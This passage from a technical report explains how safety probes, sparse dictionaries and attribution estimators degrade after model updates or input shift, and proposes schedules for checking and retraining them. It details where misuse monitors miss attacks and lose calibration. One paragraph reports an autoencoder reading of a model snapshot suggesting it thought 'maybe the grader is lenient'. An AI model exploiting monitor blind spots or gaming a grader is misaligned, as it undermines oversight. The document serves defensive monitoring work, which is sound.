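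The figures in the table depend on choosing a good source model. Bakker and Louizos trained a probe on each of three or five models and picked the one that worked best on the others. Without this selection, the average AUROC for mathematics was 0.752 instead of 0.780. The losses also look larger at a fixed false-positive rate. At 10% false positives, the probe identified 49.1% of correct mathematical solutions before transfer and 38.7% after. Neither measure tests a threshold carried over from the old model, so an operator would still need to set a new one.

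Angles can also help when the text changes. Probes trained on competition mathematics and tested on school-level word problems, with the same model, had an AUROC of 0.753 when they used angles and 0.630 when they used ordinary activations. On unsafe responses, the two kinds of probe did about equally well when the dataset changed.

#### After a model update

Bakker and Louizos also tested angle-based probes on the refusal fine-tunes that had damaged their ordinary XSTest probes. The table gives the range of average losses across each model's four fine-tunes.

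| Model | Ordinary probe, one layer | Angles, one layer | Angles, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

The version that joins six layers is much more robust than the ordinary probes, but the angles may not be the main reason. With only one layer, using angles made the losses on the 7B model worse. A fairer comparison would include an ordinary probe trained on all six layers together.

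The rotation argument doesn't explain the result either. In these tests, the anchors' activations came from the old model, so an update that rotated the new activations would change their angles to the anchors. Bakker and Louizos expected running the anchors through the updated model to help. This reduced most of the losses with one layer, but with six layers it often made little difference and sometimes made the probe worse.

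#### Transfer can fail when the information is there

Transfer failed most clearly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The transferred mathematics probes had an AUROC of 0.524, close to chance, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.787. GPT-OSS uses only some of its parameters for each token, which might change how its activations are organised, but it differs from the other models in too many ways to tell whether this caused the failure. Probes for correct answers to multiple-choice questions did transfer well to it, with an average AUROC of 0.944.

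Llama 3.2 3B shows a similar pattern on the two-choice version of TruthfulQA. A probe trained on this model did well, but every probe from another model was near chance. Llama 3.2 3B was the least accurate of the tested models on these questions, and across the question-answering tasks, probes transferred less well to models that often answered wrongly. On another set of questions, a probe transferred from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one had an AUROC of 0.948, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance.

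The selection procedure can't detect these failures, because it uses labels only from the source models. An operator therefore needs some labelled examples for the new model before relying on a transferred probe. Old labels are enough if they describe the prompt, as in XSTest. If the probe predicts whether an answer is correct or unsafe, someone has to grade the new model's answers.

### Stitching two models together

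Realignment can also connect models of different sizes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit two maps between a small model and a larger one from the same family:

up(h) = P_up h + b_up,  down(h) = P_down h + b_down.

They train the maps on ordinary text to predict one model's activations from the other's, with a penalty when mapping an activation from either model to the other and back doesn't return the original.

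One way to reuse a small model's probe on a larger model is to map the larger model's activations into the small model's activation space and apply the probe unchanged. On eight classification tasks, a probe from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter model as one trained directly on the larger model. Both models are very small by current standards and were trained on the same text, which probably makes the match easier.

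A sparse dictionary can move in the other direction. Mapping an activation down, applying the small model's dictionary and mapping the reconstruction back up is equivalent to using a new dictionary on the larger model, with

W_E′ = W_E P_down,  b_E′ = W_E b_down + b_E,
W_D′ = P_up W_D,  b_D′ = P_up b_D + b_up.

The result isn't good enough to use directly. Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, it left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, so the transferred latents cover only part of the larger model's activation space. This limit doesn't apply when the old and new versions have the same width, as after an ordinary update.

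The transferred dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. On the Pythia models, Chen and colleagues reached an explained variance of around 90% with 30% to 50% less computation than training from random weights, even counting the computation needed to fit the maps. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved. The estimate assumes that the activations are already stored.

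The latents' directions moved less during this training than in training from a random start, so more of the old descriptions might still apply, but an operator would have to recheck them.

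## Reports from deployed systems and a schedule for checking and retraining

To study model shift, researchers usually freeze a probe, change the model and measure how much worse the probe performs. Shire and Kim note that their study assumes the model is replaced while the probe stays frozen, and they make no claim about any particular product. Developers' own reports suggest that at least some of them retrain their probes when the model changes, but give few details about when they retrain or how they check the result.

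### What developers disclose

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in live Gemini products. They explain how they fit a probe and choose its threshold, but their main text gives no schedule for repeating either step. They did take a useful precaution in choosing their data, drawing the ordinary short prompts for training from one Google product and those for validation and testing from another. The validation prompts exclude coding requests, and the test prompts are all coding requests. The chosen probe's false-alarm rate of 0.7% on these test prompts therefore reflects a change of both users and subject.

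*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a safeguard at Anthropic whose first stage is a linear probe. The team ran the safeguard in shadow mode on production traffic, scoring real conversations without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. A shadow run is a good way to count false alarms among current users before a new probe takes effect, but it doesn't reveal missed attacks, because nobody labels the traffic that passes.

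Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar arrangement for cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic, and a language-model classifier examines whatever the probe flags. Anthropic repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers to the classifiers' training data and gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks. It tested the safeguards' resistance to attack on an earlier snapshot of the model, saved during training, and says that its safeguards "generally operate equivalently across model snapshots". The card gives no figures for that claim, and its account of the cyber safeguards doesn't say whether Anthropic refits the probe or resets its threshold for each model.

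The card also reports readings from a *natural language autoencoder*, a learned explainer that turns the activation at each token into a short description. While an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 was auditing expenses, the descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the task nor the model's visible text mentioned a grader. The visible text can't confirm such a reading, so its value depends on how accurately the explainer describes that snapshot's activations. The section reports no test of the explainer's accuracy on the snapshot or on the released model.

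Developers also retrain classifiers when their own rules change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote its rules for which biology questions to block on a model already in use. The company then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and verified that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests. Similarly, Opus 5's safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which an earlier model's safeguards blocked. After such a change, some stored prompts have the wrong label, and an operator has to relabel them before using them in a check.

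A safeguard can also fail because it isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover conversations with feedback contractors for eleven months. Sending a harmful test prompt through every route that real traffic takes would probably reveal a gap like this, but rescoring stored prompts offline would not.

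### How many labels a new probe needs

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) says that a developer must retrain its probe, with new labels, for each new model and each new area of harm. Wei works at Anthropic, so the remark probably reflects practice there. The paper takes the need for retraining as its starting point and never tests how long a frozen probe would last.

After a model update, a team can retrain a prompt classifier on its old labelled prompts. The team needs new labels only to cover a new area of harm or to train a probe that judges the model's own answers.

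Wu and Wei ask how good the new probe will be. They built six datasets, each with up to a million labels, from paired examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, a question about which home printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes is paired with a harmless one about "stage money". They trained probes on 20 base models from five families and measured each probe's error as E = 1 − AUROC.

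Their main results concern the kind of probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reads every layer and scores every token. On the task of telling true statements from false ones, with Qwen2.5 models and a million labels, its error follows a power law:

E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22),

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.86. With a smaller number of labels D, the error is

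E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N).

With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, which is chance. As D grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches E(N). Achieving half of the possible improvement takes 3,400/√N labels, so larger models need fewer. The formula gives about 4,800 labels for the smallest model (0.5B) and 400 for the largest (72B). When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, they found 8,200 and 240, so the shared constant is only a rough guide for the smallest and largest models.

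To find the number of labels for a target error t, we rearrange the formula:

D = (3,400/√N) · (0.5 − t) / (t − E(N)).

In Wu and Wei's example, a team has trained probes on Qwen2.5 models of up to 7B parameters, with up to 10,000 labels each. The probe on the 7B model has an error of 0.14, and the team wants to reduce it to 0.13.

| | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Size N, in billions | 7.6 | 14.8 |
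| Lowest possible error, E(N) | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| Labels needed, from the formula above | 13,400 | 6,900 |
| Labels needed, as Wu and Wei predict | 14,900 | 7,230 |
| Their predicted labels × N | 113,000 | 107,000 |

The two estimates differ because Wu and Wei fitted their prediction only to the team's 24 measurements on the smaller models, while the constants above come from all seven sizes. Multiplying the number of labels by model size gives a rough measure of the compute needed to process the examples. By that measure, the 14B model needs about 5% less compute, and the later measurements confirmed that it needed less. In 73% of 45 such decisions, the laws correctly predicted which option would need less compute. But a team can rarely change its product's model to suit a probe, so the figure of 14,900 labels matters more to it than the comparison.

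These figures predict performance on test data that closely resembles the training data. The test statements cover kinds of fact missing from the training set, but they were constructed in the same way. The laws therefore describe a new probe's performance before any serious input shift, and the losses that Stacey and colleagues measured across tasks would be additional.

The constants also depend on the task and the model family. On some public safety datasets, 32 labels are enough for a nearly perfect probe. Shire and Kim trained probes on 3,200 prompts and got AUROCs above 0.90, whereas the formula gives 0.79 for the truth task on a 7B model with that many labels. Doubling a model's size reduces the error by 24% in one family and by 7% in another. A team would first have to fit the laws to its own task on several smaller models. When Wu and Wei did this, they predicted the next model's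 error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

The laws come from base models, but deployed models have usually had post-training. In a smaller test on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the error was lower at every size, so the base-model figures may be slightly pessimistic. A more serious limitation is that the target is an AUROC. In the earlier Gaussian model, an error of 0.13 corresponds to catching only 23% of positive examples at a 1% false-positive rate.

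The laws can also help a team choose a probe design. For the 32B Qwen model, they predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake a simple last-token probe at 9,300 labels, and the measured crossover was 9,100. However, Laubrock found that last-token probes degrade much more after post-training than probes averaged over the text, so a last-token probe chosen because labels are scarce may need retraining sooner.

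### What a sample can show

A probe with a true false-positive rate of 1% flags ten out of 1,000 benign prompts on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. About 95% of samples contain between four and 16 flags, so the measured rate is usually between 0.4% and 1.6%. If the operator raises an alarm at 17 or more flags, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%, and the chance of detecting a doubled rate is about 78%. With 5,000 prompts, the usual range narrows to 0.7–1.3%, and the check almost never misses a doubling.

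Setting a threshold involves the same noise. If the operator sets it at the tenth-highest of 1,000 benign scores, the true false-positive rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

After a model update, the operator can reduce noise by running the same prompts through both models. Suppose the old model's probe flags ten prompts, and the new one flags those ten and ten more. If the update had no systematic effect, each prompt whose result changed would be equally likely to gain or lose a flag, and the chance that all ten gained one would be 1 in 1,024. Ten and twenty flags in two separate samples would be much weaker evidence, because the difference is less than two standard deviations. Input shift doesn't allow this pairing, because the new prompts have no old counterparts.

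Stricter thresholds require much larger samples. If a system's true false-positive rate is 0.05%, a sample of 1,000 benign prompts contains no false alarms 61% of the time. Even if the rate doubles, the sample contains none 37% of the time. Estimating a rate this low to within 20% takes about 100 false alarms, or about 200,000 benign prompts.

#### Missed attacks and rare categories

Suppose a probe catches all n labelled harmful prompts in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below roughly 3/n.

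| Harmful prompts, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 47 | 6.2% |
| 99 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Shire and Kim's canary sets had 47 to 99 prompts per category. A probe that caught every prompt could still have a true miss rate as high as 6% with 47 prompts, or 3% with 99. Probes rarely get a perfect score. The rolling-window probe of Kramár and colleagues misses 8.58% of short attacks. At that rate it would miss about four of 47 prompts, a result compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

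Bounding the miss rate separately for each category takes still more prompts. If the operator tests n prompts in each of 20 categories and finds no misses, the upper bound for each category must be about 6/n, instead of 3/n, to give 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each category would take about 600 prompts per category with no misses.

Live traffic is a poor source of these prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 asks for help with a particular weapon, finding 300 such requests by random sampling means labelling about 30 million prompts. Reading conversations the probe has already flagged is much faster but leaves out the attacks it missed. Anthropic drew its test conversations about vulnerability discovery from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, so they can be used to measure how often the safeguards block legitimate security work,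 but not what the probes miss.

Harmful test prompts therefore have to come mostly from experts and red-teamers. The 3/n bound applies to attacks like theirs, but real attackers may phrase their requests differently.

### Checking by event and by calendar

A developer that serves its own model knows when the weights will change, so it can check every tool before the new version goes live. A team that uses its tools on someone else's model may not hear about a change, so it can run a few fixed prompts every day and compare the tools' scores with the previous day's. Judging from Shire and Kim's hardware test, changing the processor should make little difference to the scores, so a larger jump suggests that the weights, the template or the settings have changed.

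Some input shifts also have a date, such as a launch in a new country or support for longer documents. Others do not, as when users gradually turn to new subjects or a new jailbreak spreads, and regular checks are the only way to find these. If checks run every P days and each one catches the shift with probability q, the average delay is

P/2 + P(1/q − 1) = P(1/q − 1/2).

The first term is the average wait for the next check, and the second is the time lost to checks that miss the shift. With 1,000 benign prompts per check and a doubled false-positive rate, q is 0.78, so the average delay is 5.5 days for weekly checks and 23 days for monthly ones. For a service with a million benign prompts a day, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% would cause about 55,000 extra false alarms before weekly checks detected it, or about 235,000 with monthly checks.

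Anthropic combines the two approaches in its wider safety reporting. It publishes a system card with each model, and its February 2026 Risk Report calls for reports on all its models every three to six months. In a May 2025 report on stricter safeguards, Anthropic warned that the safeguards may become more or less effective as attackers and defenders adapt, and promised continual monitoring. These commitments concern whole safety assessments and do not set an interval for individual probes.

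An operator trying to choose that interval well would want a record of one frozen probe's error rates over months of live traffic. Neither Kramár and colleagues nor the Opus 5 card's account of its cyber safeguards provides one. The experiments by Duan and by Shire and Kim show when to check after a model change, but not how quickly ordinary traffic drifts.

#### Which changes should trigger a check

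| Change | Response | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, a new adapter or a new model version | Full check | Strong: frozen probes often lost AUROC in Duan's tests, and thresholds failed in Shire and Kim's |
| New chat template, system message or position settings | Full check | Moderate: several failures coincided with such changes, but no test isolated them |
| Quantisation | Spot check | Strong for AUROC, untested for frozen thresholds |
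| Pruning | Full check | Moderate: tests on dictionaries found damage, and probes are untested |
| Merging an adapter that has passed a check | Daily fixed prompts only | Strong: merged and unmerged adapters did almost identical damage |
| New users, subjects, languages or text lengths | Labelled sample of the new text | Strong: probes failed on new tasks and on long prompts |
| New rules about what to flag | Relabel the stored prompts and retrain | Judgement, in line with Anthropic's practice |

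Duan also recommends checking probes by default after fine-tuning. A team with many probes can start with those that failed after the last update, because the same ones tend to fail again. About three-quarters of the probe and layer combinations that had a big drop under either LoRA or QLoRA had one under both.

The spot check after quantisation should count false alarms, which Duan did not measure.

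### A worked schedule

Suppose a company runs a misuse probe on its chat assistant with a 1% false-positive rate. Its researchers also read thirty latents of a dictionary trained on the same model, and they use an attribution estimator to explain the decisions of a separate loan classifier. The schedules below are one reasonable way to maintain the three tools, and the last column gives the basis for each step.

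#### The probe

| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Store 5,000 benign prompts for setting the threshold, 5,000 more for checking it, and 100 labelled harmful prompts per category | Arithmetic for the sizes, judgement for the categories |
| Any change of weights, template or settings | Run the second benign set through the new model. If the false-positive rate is outside 0.7–1.3%, set a new threshold on the first set | Experiment for the repair, arithmetic for the limits |
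| Next | Measure detection in each category. If it has fallen by 10 points, or AUROC by 0.05, realign the activations, set the threshold again and repeat both measurements | Experiment for realignment, judgement for the limits and the order |
| If detection is still too low | Retrain on the labelled training prompts, run through the new model | Experiment |
| After quantisation | Run 1,000 benign prompts | Experiment for the low risk to AUROC, judgement for the size |
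| New product, language or text length | Collect 300 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts in the new form | Experiment for the risk, arithmetic for the sizes |
| Every day | Send fixed harmful and benign prompts through every route that traffic takes | Judgement |
| Every month | Label 1,000 random prompts from live traffic | Arithmetic for the size, judgement for the interval |

An update like the one from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, which multiplied the false-positive rate by 3.2, would make the probe flag about 160 of the 5,000 benign prompts instead of 50. The company would set a new threshold and then check how well the probe still detects its target. If AUROC had barely changed, as in that update, the company could probably stop there. Shire and Kim cite a precedent from computer security, where a researcher named Berlin recalibrates a detector on benign scores at every model release.

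If the company has to retrain, it should compare several probe designs. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points. Picking the best run by validation reduced the test error by a median of only 0.003, while the difference between the best design and a plain averaged linear probe was 0.039. The best design for the old model may not be the best for the new one, though they did not test this.

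The monthly sample mainly measures false alarms, so the company would also need to keep adding attacks from recent red-teaming to the harmful set. How often to do so is a matter of judgement.

#### The dictionary

| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Store ordinary text, conversations in the model's own format, and the passages behind each of the thirty descriptions | Experiment for including the chat format, judgement for the amount |
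| Any change of weights | Measure explained variance on the stored text, with and without outlier tokens | Experiment |
| Next | Run the thirty sets of passages through both models and review any latent whose old and new activity correlate below 0.8 | Experiment for the risk, judgement for the limit |
| If explained variance has fallen by more than 0.05 | Train the dictionary further on about 5 million tokens, then test all thirty latents again | Experiment for the repair and the retest, judgement for the limit |
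| After quantisation | Repeat the measurement of explained variance on a small sample | Judgement |
| After pruning | Measure the model's own loss as well as the reconstruction error | Experiment |
| A new subject area | Look for important concepts that have no latent, and train a new dictionary if there are many | Experiment for the gaps, judgement for when to retrain |
| Every three months | Describe the thirty latents again from recent text and compare with the old descriptions | Judgement |

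The company can limit the work by checking only the latents it uses. A dictionary may have tens of thousands of others, and it does no harm if the meaning of an unused latent changes. Before using a latent that wasn't in the earlier checks, a researcher should test its description on the current model.

The figure of 5 million tokens comes from the experiment that adapted a Mistral base dictionary to the chat model. Another model may need more, so the company should continue training until explained variance stops improving. It should also keep the old version of the dictionary, because earlier findings refer to its latents.

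#### The attribution estimator

| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any retraining of the loan classifier | Retrain the estimator, along with any surrogate it uses | Mathematics; no direct experiment |
| Before the new estimator goes live | Run the slow method twice on 400 recent applications and compare | Mathematics for the method, judgement for the size |
| A new group of applicants | Make the same comparison on 400 of their applications | One transfer test on text, otherwise judgement |
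| Every month | Make the comparison on 100 recent applications | Judgement |

Retraining is the default for the estimator because a frozen one gives the same outputs even when the classifier changes, whereas a frozen probe often still ranks prompts well.

The comparison needs compute but no human labels. If the standard deviation of the squared errors is about equal to their mean, a sample of 100 applications estimates that mean to within about 20%, and a sample of 400 to within about 10%, before allowing for noise in the slow method. It makes sense to use 400 before a release, when the company has to decide whether to rely on the new estimator, while 100 is enough to notice a large change in the following months.

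The company should also check how the estimator ranks the features, since Yang and colleagues found that an estimator can have a low squared error and still rank them badly. An applicant who reads that income mattered most, when debts mattered more, may try to fix the wrong problem. If the company explains only a few dozen decisions a month, it could run the slow method for each one and skip the schedule.
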